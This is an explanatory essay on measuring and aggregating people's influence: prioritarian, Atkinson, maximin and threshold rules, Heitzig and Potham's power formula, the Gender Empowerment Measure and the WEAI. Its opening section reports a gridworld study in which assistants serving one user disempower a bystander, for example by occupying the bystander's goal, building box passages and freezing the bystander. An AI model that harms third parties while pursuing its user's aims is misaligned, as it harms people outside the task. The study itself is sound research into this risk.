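*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens to other people when an AI system tries to increase one person's influence. The simulation places a user, a bystander and an assistant that serves only the user in a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each earn a point for reaching a goal square, after which a new goal appears elsewhere. The assistant can help by moving boxes out of the way.

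Each person's empowerment score measured how much their actions affected where they ended up three steps later. The score was related to channel capacity, but it used a given pattern of behaviour instead of the best possible one. Yang and colleagues counted a bystander as disempowered if their score over a whole episode was lower with the trained assistant than with an assistant that acted at random.

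They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four capability levels, and trained two kinds of assistant. One maximised the user's empowerment without knowing the user's goal, and the other worked out the goal and helped the user reach it. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Helping with the user's inferred goal |
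|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made no significant difference for the two weaker kinds of assistant but a large difference for the two stronger kinds. More capable assistants did not always do more damage. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user, so it gets in the bystander's way less often. To explain the 96 per cent, they hypothesise that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove it, whereas the other assistant already assumes in its calculations that the bystander will move at random.

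The assistant harmed the bystander in several ways. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode. In another, it built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it. In a third, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, which the assistant never moved because the user had no use for that corner.

These percentages don't estimate how often a real assistant would harm the people around its user. The program that generated the layouts always started the user in a spot where boxes could trap them, and three occupants on 25 squares are bound to get in each other's way. The simulated people were fixed route-planning programs that couldn't complain, bargain or join forces, as real people do to defend much of their influence. With only one bystander, the grid also can't show what happens when small losses fall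 on many people.

A gridworld experiment can show that a mechanism exists. Nobody trained these assistants to harm the bystander, and the rate of harm changed with the objective even when the layouts stayed the same, so the layouts alone can't explain the harm. It seems reasonable to expect the same mechanism wherever an assistant serves one person in a space that others share, though we don't know how strong it would be.

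Yang and colleagues then trained the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, which is the total rule for a society of two. They used a separate set of 110 layouts in which a person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Compared with that assistant, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of these 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the user earned significantly fewer points and the bystander significantly more.

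Using a sum could explain the bystander's mixed results, since a sum allows any action that helps the user more than it harms the bystander, but imperfect training could also explain them. The user lost points by reaching fewer goals, which isn't the same as losing influence. But in one layout that Yang and colleagues illustrate, the user's empowerment also fell. Both people still did better there than with an assistant acting at random.

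Yang and colleagues describe the equal weights as a choice and say there is no ground truth about whom an assistant should prioritise. They add that an assistant with many bystanders would need to know what actions each of them could take, which may be unrealistic. With equal weights and a thousand bystanders, the user's empowerment would be one term among 1,001, and it's hard to see why anyone would pay for an assistant like that.

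## Giving more weight to people with less influence

A prioritarian rule adds up contributions from individuals, as the total rule does, but a gain counts for more when the person receiving it has less. Philosophers and economists developed this idea for wellbeing and income, and most of it also applies to influence, though there are some complications about units.

### Priority and equality

In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) discusses an example from Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability, and can move either to a suburb where the healthy child would flourish or to a city where the other child could get special medical treatment. Parfit puts the healthy child's wellbeing at 25 and the disabled child's at 9 in the suburb, compared with 20 and 10 in the city. The suburb has the higher total, 34 against 30, but Nagel thinks helping the worse-off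 child is more urgent, even though that child would gain less.

Two ideas could support choosing the city. Egalitarians think it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. On what Parfit calls the priority view, "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are", and how they compare with anyone else is irrelevant. Parfit compares being worse off to being at a high altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

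Egalitarianism and the priority view disagree about cases where the better off lose something and nobody gains. An egalitarian must call this an improvement in one respect, because it reduces inequality. Many people find that absurd, and Parfit calls this objection the levelling down objection. The priority view avoids it because it doesn't count such a loss as an improvement in any respect.

The objection is less obviously right when applied to influence. Suppose Person A in Concentrated went from 64 options to 2, the same number as everyone else. Any prioritarian measure would fall, yet many people would welcome the change. One explanation is that they fear what A might do to the other four. In that case, the danger should already lower the other four's scores, as it does to some extent in Heitzig and Potham's score, which averages over the goals other people might have. But someone who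 objects to large inequalities of power even when the powerful never interfere with anyone needs an egalitarian measure, or at least a separate figure for inequality.

Parfit also assumes that each extra unit is a roughly equal benefit, however well off the recipient is. Without that assumption, it makes no sense to ask whether an equal benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Whether the total in bits is a prioritarian rule therefore depends on whether options or bits are the equal units. If options are, the total is already prioritarian, because one bit is one extra option to a person who has one and 64 extra options to a person who has 64. If bits are, the total gives nobody priority, and a prioritarian has to give more weight to people with fewer bits, as Heitzig and Potham do.

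The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) describes an argument by Matthew Adler that can also be applied to influence. Suppose a policy would take one unit of influence from a person who has a lot and give one unit to a person who has little. Each has a claim to the outcome that is better for them, and the amounts at stake are equal. If what people already have makes any difference to the strength of their claims, it presumably makes the second person's claim stronger. A defender of the total rule can still reply that it makes no difference. The more familiar argument that poor people get more out of an extra pound doesn't help here, and Parfit sets it aside because he is asking about equal benefits, not equal sums of money.

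### The Pigou–Dalton principle

Economists express priority as a checkable condition called the Pigou–Dalton principle, after Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. Under this principle, a society's value increases when influence moves from a person with more to a person with less without reversing their order. For example, if four people have scores of 10, 2, 25 and 5, moving three units from the first to the second gives 7, 5, 25 and 5, which has a higher value.

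The strength of the principle depends on whether influence is measured in options or bits. In Concentrated, moving one option from Person A to Person B leaves them with 63 and 3 options. Moving one bit leaves them with 32 and 4, so A loses 32 options and B gains two. Someone could easily accept the principle for options and reject it for bits. The total in bits satisfies only the version for options.

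Some rules that are not prioritarian also satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an argument by Lara Buchak, which starts from the same thought experiment as Harsanyi's. She argues that someone who doesn't know which member of a society they will be should give extra weight to the bad possibilities. The resulting rule weights people by rank, with the most weight on the lowest score, the next most on the second lowest, and so on. It satisfies Pigou–Dalton, but its comparison of two outcomes can depend on people whose scores are the same in both.

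The encyclopedia illustrates this with three people, whose scores are weighted 3, 2 and 1 from lowest to highest. A change moves Able from 50 to 54 and Baker from 100 to 90, while Rick's score stays the same. If Rick has 70, the weighted sum rises from 390 to 392. If he has 10, it falls from 230 to 228. Rick's score therefore determines whether the change counts as an improvement, even if he lived in ancient Egypt or lives on Mars.

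Separability rules this out by requiring that unaffected people make no difference to the ranking. A rule must be prioritarian if it satisfies separability, Pigou–Dalton and continuity (a society ranked above another stays there after small enough changes in the scores), counts every gain as good, and ignores who has which score. A prioritarian rule adds up g(x) for each person, where x is the person's score and g keeps rising, but more and more slowly. Separability seems as reasonable for influence as for wellbeing, because any power a third person has over the first two should be reflected in the first two people's scores.

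### Atkinson's equivalent

A sum of transformed scores is hard to interpret, because its units mean nothing by themselves. In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a way round this for incomes. The equally distributed equivalent is the score which, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. For scores x, Atkinson's formula is:

equivalent = (average of x^(1 − ε))^(1 / (1 − ε))

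The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how averse to inequality the measure is. At ε = 0, the equivalent is the ordinary average, which is 14.4 options for Concentrated. As ε approaches 1, the equivalent becomes the geometric mean, which comes from averaging the scores in bits and converting the result back into options. For Concentrated, that is 4 options. At ε = 2, it is the harmonic mean, or the number of people divided by the sum of 1/x, which is about 2.5. With very large ε, it approaches 2, the lowest score in the society.

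Comparing the equivalent with the average shows how much the inequality lowers the measure. At ε = 2, the five people in Concentrated could give up 83 per cent of their combined options without lowering the measure, provided they shared the rest equally.

### The Gender Empowerment Measure

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) applied a formula of this kind to power 30 years before Heitzig and Potham did. Its *Human Development Report 1995* introduced the Gender Empowerment Measure and published values for 116 countries, from 0.757 for Sweden to 0.111 for Afghanistan. The measure gave equal weight to income, to women's and men's shares of managerial and professional jobs, and to their shares of parliamentary seats. UNDP included income as a source of economic power that lets people "exercise a broader range of options", which is close to the idea of influence as a capacity.

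UNDP set inequality aversion at 2, which makes the equivalent a harmonic mean. In 1994 women held an average of 10 per cent of parliamentary seats worldwide, and men held the other 90. If women and men are equally numerous, the harmonic mean of the two shares is:

2 / (1/10 + 1/90) = 18

The harmonic mean of women's and men's shares of parliamentary seats is 50 under parity. An ordinary average would be useless here because it is always 50, even for a parliament with no women. The harmonic mean also rises faster when women's share is low. An increase in their share from 10 to 20 per cent raises it from 18 to 32, but an increase from 40 to 50 per cent raises it only from 48 to 50. The formula would require dividing by zero if either share were zero, so UNDP entered 0.001 for countries that had no women in parliament, such as Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates.

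The measure drew criticism almost from the start. Dijkstra, in *Towards a Fresh Start in Measuring Gender Equality*, called it a "false start" because it mixed absolute levels of welfare with equality between women and men. In UNDP's own table, for example, women had a larger share of parliamentary seats, managerial jobs, professional jobs and earned income in China than in Luxembourg, yet Luxembourg ranked ten places higher, probably because it was far richer.

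Dijkstra's complaint is right if the aim is to measure gender equality. It has less force against a measure of empowerment, because an equally distributed equivalent is supposed to depend on both the total amount and how people share it. But UNDP counted the total only for income. It entered seats and jobs as shares, so a country could raise its score by getting richer but not by giving its parliament more power. A seat in a parliament that approved whatever the government proposed counted as much as a seat in one that could bring the government down.

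Nathan (2008), in *Gender-based Indicators in Human Development*, found that because the formula weights women and men by their shares of the population, the value rises when the better-off group makes up a larger share. Suppose that women hold 10 per cent of seats, and that selective abortion and neglect have reduced them to 48 per cent of the population. Their absence raises the country's value from 18, which it would be with equal numbers of women and men, to about 18.6.

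The measure has two further limitations as a model for aggregating individual influence. It has only two entries, women and men, so it treats a female minister and a woman with no say over anything as if each had women's average influence. It also counts the positions people hold, not those they could have had, so, as UNDP acknowledged, the outcomes could come from structural barriers or from women's and men's own choices.

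UNDP reviewed the measure in 2005–6. By then, according to Klasen and Schüler (2011) in *Reforming the Gender-Related Development Index and the Gender Empowerment Measure*, critics had been attacking it on conceptual and empirical grounds for a decade. UNDP replaced it with the Gender Inequality Index in 2010, but Klasen writes in *UNDP's Gender-related measures* that UNDP has still not produced a clear and well-measured index for comparing gender inequality across countries. Most of the criticism concerns the formula's inputs. The harmonic mean has drawn less criticism, and it also appears in the rule that Heitzig and Potham derive.

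### Deriving a rule from axioms

Heitzig and Potham measure the power of a population at a given moment as:

P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people)

Here I is a person's score in bits, and ξ (xi) is the inequality aversion, a number above 0. The formula is derived from nine axioms, some standard in welfare economics and some unusual.

Individualism and anonymity mean that P depends only on how many people have each score. Individualism is more disputable, because a group can have influence that none of its members has alone. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could also score groups and include those scores in P.

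The third axiom is that P is continuous and strictly increasing, so that small changes in influence change P only slightly and every gain raises it. This excludes maximin, under which a gain to anyone above the bottom leaves P unchanged. It also excludes counting the people below a threshold, because that count jumps when someone crosses the threshold.

Independence is the same condition as separability. A theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu shows that independence and the first three axioms together imply that P has the form F(f(I₁) + f(I₂) + …), where the same function f applies to each person's influence and F applies to the sum. The remaining axioms determine f and F.

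The most unusual axiom is "disempowerment focus". If a new person joins the society and their influence grows without limit, P must approach the value it had before they joined. So f(I) must approach zero as I grows. Since f always increases with influence, it must be negative for anyone with finite influence. Each person contributes a deficit that shrinks as their influence grows. A designer who wanted to credit a society for what its most capable members can do would have no reason to accept this axiom.

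Delay invariance seems easier to accept. It requires that the ranking of two societies stay the same when delays reduce everyone's influence by the same number of bits. For example, if everything takes longer and everyone's discounted chance of reaching every goal halves, then with ζ = 2 everyone has a quarter as many options and loses two bits. Only three shapes of f satisfy the axiom: an exponential curve that gets steeper, a family that includes the total in options; a straight line, which gives the total in bits; and a curve that flattens towards a ceiling, which is −2^(−ξI) up to constants.

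Heitzig and Potham choose among the three shapes by adding either the Pigou–Dalton principle in bits or "limited trade-off", which requires that some losses be too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset. Neither is strictly necessary, because disempowerment focus has already excluded the two shapes without a ceiling. Each of these three axioms is enough by itself to pick out the third shape, so anyone who dislikes the result has to reject all three or reject an earlier axiom.

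Delay invariance is the best candidate for rejection. Pigou–Dalton alone allows quite mild priority for the weak. For example, a designer could add up the square roots of people's scores in bits, so that transfers to the weak would raise the total but large enough gains could always offset a loss. That rule violates delay invariance, however, and the two conditions together put a ceiling on how much anyone's gains can count. It is not obvious that a ranking of societies should stay the same when everyone loses the same number of bits, as delay invariance requires. Inequality may matter little when everyone has a great deal of influence, and much more when a uniform loss has left some people with almost none.

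The last axiom is that the values of independent parts of a single person's life add up. This makes F a logarithm. The axiom affects the scale of P but not the ranking of any two societies, so no conclusion about distribution depends on it.

With ξ = 1, each person's deficit is simply 1 divided by their number of options. The three societies then score as follows:

| Society | Sum of deficits | P |
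|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.25 | −0.32 |
| One Left Behind | 1.50 | −0.58 |
| Concentrated | 2.02 | −1.01 |

Equal has the highest value, although it has the lowest total in options and ties for the lowest in bits. In One Left Behind, Person E accounts for two-thirds of the deficit. In Concentrated, Person A's deficit is 1/64, so increasing A's options from 64 to a million would raise P only from −1.01 to −1.00. No gain to A could offset the other four people's losses relative to Equal.

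The rule is much less favourable to concentration than either total. In the earlier example, each of the eight billion people either reaches the maximum of a million options or drops from four options to one. Keeping total options constant required about 24,000 people at the maximum, and keeping total bits constant required about 800 million. Keeping P constant at ξ = 1 requires just over six billion, because each loser's deficit grows by 0.75 while each winner's shrinks by at most 0.25, so it takes slightly more than three winners to offset each loser.

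It also means that the influence monster should get less money than other people, because she gets more options from each pound. Suppose she shares £100,000 with four people and gets twice as many options per pound as they do. P at ξ = 1 is highest when she gets about £15,000 and the others get about £21,000 each, which still leaves her with more options than any of them.

### From the average to the lowest score

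P is an awkward number to read. It is negative for Equal, where everyone has two bits, and Heitzig and Potham suggest thinking of a negative value as aggregate disempowerment. Adding people always lowers it, however much influence they have. Even for a society of one, P is ξ times the person's score, not the score itself. A version that uses the average deficit avoids all of this:

mean version = −(1/ξ) × log₂ (average of 2^(−ξI))

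For populations of the same size, it gives the same ranking as P. It is also Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent, expressed in bits, with ε = 1 + ξ, so UNDP's inequality aversion of 2 corresponds to ξ = 1. The table shows the mean version for the three societies at different values of ξ.

| ξ | Equal | One Left Behind | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.10 | 1.52 |
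| 1 | 2.00 | 1.74 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.12 | 1.16 |
| Very large | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

When ξ is close to 0, the curve 2^(−ξI) is almost a straight line over the range of the scores, so the mean version is almost the ordinary average in bits. When ξ is very large, the largest deficit makes up almost all of the total. At ξ = 10, for instance, Person E in One Left Behind has a deficit of 1, and the other four have about a billionth each. The mean version is then close to the lowest score in the society, as under maximin.

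Between these extremes the ranking changes twice. One Left Behind ranks above Equal until ξ reaches about 0.64, and it falls below Concentrated when ξ passes about 1.89. Equal ranks above Concentrated at every value of ξ, because both have the same average in bits and only Concentrated is unequal. So people who accept all the axioms can still disagree about which of the three societies is the most empowered.

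Parfit says that the priority view doesn't specify how much priority to give the worse off, and that people have to use their judgement about when large benefits to the better off outweigh smaller ones to the worse off. They can test that judgement by comparing how much an option counts for when different people receive it. At ξ = 1, an option counts for about a quarter as much when the person receiving it already has twice as many options. Heitzig and Potham calculated in their 2025 version that making up for taking one option from a person with many requires giving at least two to someone equally powerful, or at least five to someone with twice as many.

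### When concentrating resources still wins

Whether a prioritarian rule recommends equal shares depends on how influence grows with resources. Heitzig and Potham consider an AI system that divides a stock of resources between two people. If influence in bits rises in proportion to resources, or more slowly, P is highest when both get half. The employer who can buy one yes-or-no choice from each person she pays is a proportional case. If there is enough money to pay ten employees, the total in bits is the same whether two employers split the money evenly or one gets it all. At ξ = 1, though, P is 4 for the even split and almost 0 if one employer gets everything.

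An uneven split of resources is better than an even one only if influence rises steeply enough with resources. If f(m) is the number of bits that someone gets from resources m, the curve 2^(−ξf(m)) can't be convex everywhere, meaning that over some range each extra unit of resources must reduce the deficit by more than the unit before. This can happen when a small amount of money is nearly useless and a large amount is very useful.

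For example, two tenants might each be fighting an eviction in court, with one legal fund between them. Half the fund would buy a tenant some advice, which gives them 1.5 effective options, and the whole fund would buy a full defence, which gives them 8. A tenant who gets nothing has one option. At ξ = 1, the deficits add up to 1.33 if the tenants split the fund evenly and 1.13 if one of them gets it all, so P is higher when one tenant gets everything. At ξ = 2, the sums are 0.89 and 1.02, so P is higher when they split it. When a person with no resources has one option, giving everything to one of two people can beat an even split at ξ = 1 only if half the resources would give each person fewer than two options.

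That limit makes the result easier to accept. The rule departs from equal shares only when they would leave both people with hardly any choice. It still leaves one tenant with nothing, though, and a lottery for the fund would seem fairer than letting an AI system choose who gets it.

### Protecting a person's last choice

In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham set ξ at 1 so that an AI system would have no incentive to take away someone's "last binary choice". A person with one bit has two options and a deficit of 1/2. If they lose that bit, their deficit rises by 1/2, to 1. If someone else also starts with one bit, any gain in their power lowers their deficit by less than 1/2, so it can't make up for the first person's loss.

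The protection holds only when a single other person stands to gain. With two others, the three deficits add up to 1.5 at the start. After the first person loses their choice, the sum is 1 plus the other two deficits, which is less than 1.5 if each of the two now has more than four options. Three others would each need more than three options. A million others would each need only about 2.000002, so an almost imperceptible improvement for a million people would justify taking away one person's last choice.

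According to a general result in the 2026 version, if one person drops from one bit to zero, no gains to k others who start with one bit each can offset the loss, as long as k is no more than 2^ξ − 1. This covers three other people at ξ = 2, 1,023 at ξ = 10, and eight billion at a ξ of about 33. Whether gains can offset the loss also depends on where the others start. At ξ = 1, no gains to 32 people with 64 options each could offset it, because their deficits are already so small, but giving a second option to one person who has no choice would offset it exactly.

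Someone might object that this is far too averse to inequality. Even at ξ = 1, no benefit to one person, however large, can outweigh a modest loss to another who started level with them. Most people accept some trade-offs of this kind. They might let one person go from two options to one if another could go from two to a million, particularly if nobody knew in advance who would gain. Heitzig and Potham concede that some of their axioms may seem extreme, and they single out this result, but they reply that the idea of minimal individual rights can justify the axioms. This idea, from social choice theory, is that each person should decide at least one matter for themselves. One bit is exactly one yes-or-no decision, so a person who loses their last bit no longer has any matter to decide.

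This is a good reason to protect a last choice, but it doesn't fit the rule very well. Other people normally can't override a right just by benefiting enough, but at ξ = 1 it takes only two of them to override this one.

The formula also doesn't treat the loss of a person's last choice differently from any other halving of their options, because delay invariance makes the same result hold at every level of influence. At ξ = 1, no gain to a person who has a million options can offset cutting another person from a million to half a million, even though nobody has a minimal right to a million options. Raising ξ to 33 would protect everyone's last choice against gains to the whole of humanity. It would also mean that if eight billion people had a million options each, no benefit to all the others could justify halving one person's options. Protecting the last choice without protecting every halving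 would require giving up delay invariance and putting a minimum level of influence into the rule.

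## Judging by the worst-off or by a minimum level

A simpler way to protect people with very little influence is maximin, which ranks societies only by the lowest individual score in each. The lowest scores are 4 options in Equal, 2 in Concentrated and 1 in One Left Behind, so maximin ranks the societies in that order. A prioritarian rule gives the same ranking once its inequality aversion is high enough.

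Maximin is easier to apply than rules that add scores up, because it requires knowing only whose influence is smaller, not by how much. The ranking is therefore the same whether influence is measured in options or in bits. Using shares can change the ranking, because each society has its own total. Person E has 1/33 of the options in One Left Behind, or about 3.0 per cent. Each of the four weaker people in Concentrated has 2/72, or about 2.8 per cent, so maximin applied to shares puts Concentrated last.

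Maximin often produces ties. If Person A in Concentrated fell from 64 options to 2, the lowest score would still be 2 and the ranking wouldn't change. Leximin breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on. The two versions of Concentrated tie on the four lowest scores and differ on the fifth, so leximin ranks the version where Person A has 64 options higher.

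Under either rule, no gain to Person A could make up for even a tiny loss to the person with the lowest score. But a tiny gain for the few who are worst off can also justify enormous losses for many others. Suppose one person has a single option and eight billion others have a million each. Raising that person to 1.1 options would justify cutting everyone else to 1.2.

### Rawls and the least advantaged

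The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known defence of judging institutions by how the worst-off fare under them. His difference principle requires social and economic inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, it covers powers and positions of office as well as income and wealth, so it governs some inequalities of influence. A judge, for example, has far more influence over a trial than the people who appear in court. The principle allows this if no other workable arrangement would leave the least advantaged better off.

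Part of Rawls's case for judging by the worst-off is his objection to adding up benefits across people. *A Theory of Justice* rejects the idea that benefits to other people could justify "the loss of freedom for some". Like Harsanyi, Rawls imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own place in society. A very cautious person might compare the worst position under each principle and choose the principle whose worst position was best.

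*Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls, 1974) calls maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty "two very different things". Rawls later accepted that the choice rule alone couldn't justify the difference principle. A society could instead protect basic liberties, guarantee a decent minimum income, and then maximise average welfare. Someone at the bottom of that society could live with the result, so extreme caution would be unnecessary.

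Rawls's main argument against this alternative was about reciprocity. Under the difference principle, better-off people never gain at the expense of worse-off people, whereas the alternative allows this as long as nobody falls below the minimum. The argument applies fairly well to influence, since people with little of it have reason to ask what they get from other people's power.

But reciprocity between classes doesn't guarantee reciprocity between individuals. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, objects that Rawls overlooks whether particular individuals are better or worse off than they could have been. The same objection applies to maximin. If two people's scores change from 2 and 6 to 7 and 3, the lowest score rises from 2 to 3 even though the second person has lost half their options.

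Rawls did not apply the difference principle to every kind of influence. Gilabert (2015), in *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)*, explains that equal basic liberties, including the right to vote and hold office, take priority over it. Rawls also wanted similarly gifted and motivated citizens to have "roughly an equal chance of influencing the government's policy", whatever their class. He would therefore have rejected a reform that took the vote from half the population in exchange for better economic prospects for everyone. Applying maximin to a single score for all influence could justify the reform, if the new economic options outweighed the lost vote in each person's score. Following Rawls would require at least two scores, with equality required on the political one.

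### Real freedom for those with the least

The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs applies maximin to real freedom, which is closer to influence as a whole. Real freedom is the capacity, and not just the legal right, to do whatever one might wish to do. In *Unjust inequalities*, Van Parijs (2021) says that inequalities are unjust when they come from institutions that give the people with the least real freedom less of it than they could sustainably have.

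Van Parijs defines real freedom as the ability to do whatever one might want to do. Gough (1996) explains in *Justifying Basic Income*, a review of Van Parijs's book on real freedom, that if freedom meant being able to do what one actually wants, manipulating people's wants could make them freer. Van Parijs's main practical proposal is the highest unconditional income a society can sustain, partly because it gives people bargaining power as well as purchasing power. A worker who can afford to leave a job has more influence over an employer even if she stays.

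*Self-ownership and equality* (Vallentyne, 1997) describes Van Parijs's theory as a form of leximin. Van Parijs compares several versions of maximin using two social groups. In one arrangement, both groups score 1. In another, one group scores 2 and the other still scores 1. Plain maximin ranks the arrangements equally, leximin prefers the second, and a more egalitarian version prefers the first. Van Parijs thinks the disagreement rarely matters, because if 2 and 1 are possible, then something like 1.9 and 1.1 probably is too, and every version prefers that. This is a good reply for someone designing institutions, but it doesn't help someone comparing two existing societies, because they can't add a third option.

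Richard Arneson, a philosopher who defended equal opportunity for welfare, questioned whether freedom is the right thing to distribute. If one person has a thousand options but wants none of them, and another has only ten but wants no others, it isn't obvious that justice requires giving more to the second person. Van Parijs rejects welfare as the standard because, as Gough explains, people with expensive tastes would then be entitled to more resources than people who had adapted their tastes to their circumstances. According to Schmidt, Ronald Dworkin thought that nobody could measure overall freedom and that a theory of equality already covers the reasons to care about it.

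Arneson's question is about justice, so it doesn't rule out using the lowest score to describe how influence is distributed. But if he is right to doubt that freedom is what justice should distribute, a society with a higher lowest score isn't necessarily more just.

### When one person fixes the score

In *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality*, Harsanyi (1975) argued that Rawls's maximin theory would discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone with any good fortune, even reasonably good health. The same complaint applies to influence. If one person always has only one option, everyone else could go from two options to a thousand, or back again, without changing the lowest score.

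Every large society includes newborn babies and people in comas, who have about one option each, at least in the short run. The lowest score in any large society is therefore about zero bits, so plain maximin can't distinguish between large societies and is nearly useless for detecting a general loss of influence.

Leximin breaks the tie, but in an odd way. For example, two countries might have equal populations, with 1,000 people in comas in the first and 999 in the second. Everyone else has a million options in the first country and two in the second. The 999 lowest scores are 1 in both countries, but the 1,000th-lowest is 1 in the first and 2 in the second, so leximin ranks the second country higher.

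Rawls avoided this problem by comparing groups. Shenoy and Martin state his lexical version in terms of representative people, starting with the worst-off representative and then moving to the second worst-off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls's least advantaged class includes only people who take part in economic cooperation and whose needs and abilities are within the normal range. He left the needs of people with serious disabilities to other principles. That restriction may make sense for sharing out the products of cooperation, but it would exclude many of the people with the least influence from a measure of influence.

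Van Parijs does try to include disability, but the result of his test can also depend on one person's preference. People with disabilities qualify for extra help only if there is someone whose abilities everyone would prefer to theirs. Gough points out that a single person who preferred blindness to sight would rule out compensation for blind people. Van Parijs replies that such preferences are unlikely to prevent compensation in a large, open and diverse society.

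Another solution is to average over a bottom fraction of the population. Nobody has to define social classes, and one very low score can't determine the result. But the choice between options and bits matters again. Averaging the two lowest scores in each society gives:

| Scale | Equal | Concentrated | One Left Behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 4 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Bits | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

One Left Behind ranks first in options because Person D's eight options make up for Person E's lack of choice, while Equal ranks first in bits. A real measure would probably use a smaller fraction of people, such as the bottom tenth, but it would still have to choose between options and bits, and it would still ignore gains to everyone above the cut-off.

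Averaging the scores of a bottom fraction is less sensitive to measurement error than using the lowest score alone. The lowest score in a survey tends to belong to somebody whose influence the survey has underestimated. Suppose everyone has 2 bits of influence, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a bit. The lowest score would be about 0.75 bits on average in a survey of 100 people and about 0.4 in a survey of 1,000, so a bigger survey would make the same society look worse. The average for the bottom tenth would also be too low, at about 1.1 bits, but would stay roughly the same as the survey grew. Neither method helps if the survey misses the people with the least influence, such as prisoners or people with no fixed address.

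### Having enough influence

Threshold rules judge a society against a fixed minimum instead of by its lowest score. The simplest version ranks a society higher when fewer people fall below that minimum. These rules are based on the sufficiency view, which holds that what matters is whether people have enough. Some defenders of this view add that once everyone has enough, inequality doesn't matter.

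Schmidt distinguishes two meanings of "enough" freedom. It could mean so much that any more would add nothing, but he doubts that anyone can reach that level in practice. Cheap flights, for instance, gave many Europeans a freedom to travel that had belonged mainly to the privileged, and he thinks extending that freedom beyond Europe would be valuable too, leaving aside the environmental costs. "Enough" could instead mean the amount people need for a minimally good life, which is a more plausible basis for setting a minimum level.

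Unlike Heitzig and Potham's formula, a minimum of two options would protect each person's last yes-or-no choice without giving the same protection to people with a million options. But simply counting the people who meet that minimum would still allow taking away one person's last choice to give a choice to someone who has none.

Headcounts also ignore how far below the line people are. In Schmidt's example, the line is 10. A society with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 10 has three people below the line, while a society with scores of 9, 9, 9 and 9 has four. A headcount therefore ranks the first society higher, although three of its members are far below the line. Van Parijs similarly objects that poverty counts encourage governments to help the least poor before the poorest, because the least poor are easiest to lift over the line.

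### The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index

The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index (WEAI) combines a count of disempowered women with a measure of how disempowered they are. The US Agency for International Development commissioned the index, launched in 2012, to track its Feed the Future programme. *Instructional Guide on the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index* (Alkire, Malapit and colleagues, 2013) recommends interviewing a household's main male and female decision-makers separately and in private.

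The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) later helped to develop a version for individual projects, called pro-WEAI. IFPRI's *WEAI Glossary* (2025) describes how to calculate its main component:

1. Classify each woman as adequate or inadequate on ten indicators, including ownership of land and other assets, control over the use of income, and membership of a group.
2. Calculate her empowerment score, which is the share of the ten indicators on which she is adequate.
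3. Class her as empowered if her score is at least 80 per cent, and as disempowered otherwise.
4. Find H, the share of women who are disempowered, and A, the average share of indicators on which those women are inadequate.
5. Multiply H by A to get the disempowerment index, and subtract the result from 1.

H measures how common disempowerment is, and A measures how severe it is. If a disempowered woman lost control over her income, H would stay the same but A would rise.

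The original index has five areas and gives its ten indicators unequal weights, but it combines H and A in the same way. Alkire and colleagues use a 2012 survey of the parts of Ghana where Feed the Future worked. There, 72.1 per cent of women were disempowered, and those women were inadequate on an average of 40.8 per cent of the weighted indicators. The calculation, allowing for rounding, is:

H × A = 0.721 × 0.408 ≈ 0.295

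1 − 0.295 = 0.705

For men, H was 23.8 per cent and A was 31.5 per cent, which gives a much higher score of 0.925. The complete index gives 90 per cent of the weight to the women's score and 10 per cent to a measure of equality within households. A household counts as equal if the woman is empowered or her score is at least as high as the man's. In the Ghana survey, the household measure was 0.807 and the complete index was 0.716.

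Researchers can trace the result back to particular indicators. In Ghana, for example, lack of control over resources accounted for 36 per cent of the women's disempowerment, more than any other area. A government would learn much less about what to change from an average of unexplained influence scores.

### What depth does and doesn't fix

The WEAI still has a jump at the empowerment threshold. Its main component is an average across women in which each empowered woman counts as 1 and every other woman counts as her own score. In pro-WEAI, going from seven adequate indicators to eight therefore raises a woman's contribution from 0.7 to 1, while going from two to three raises it only from 0.2 to 0.3. Helping one woman over the threshold in this way counts as much as helping three women far below it gain one indicator each. *Gender Analysis in Development* (2023), training material from the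 American Institutes for Research, includes a person who scores exactly 0.80 and counts as empowered, but who would no longer count if she lost any one of her adequate indicators.

Measuring each person's shortfall from the line would remove the jump. With a line at 80 per cent, going from 70 to 80 per cent would reduce the shortfall by as much as going from 20 to 30. Squaring the shortfalls before averaging them would give more weight to the women furthest below.

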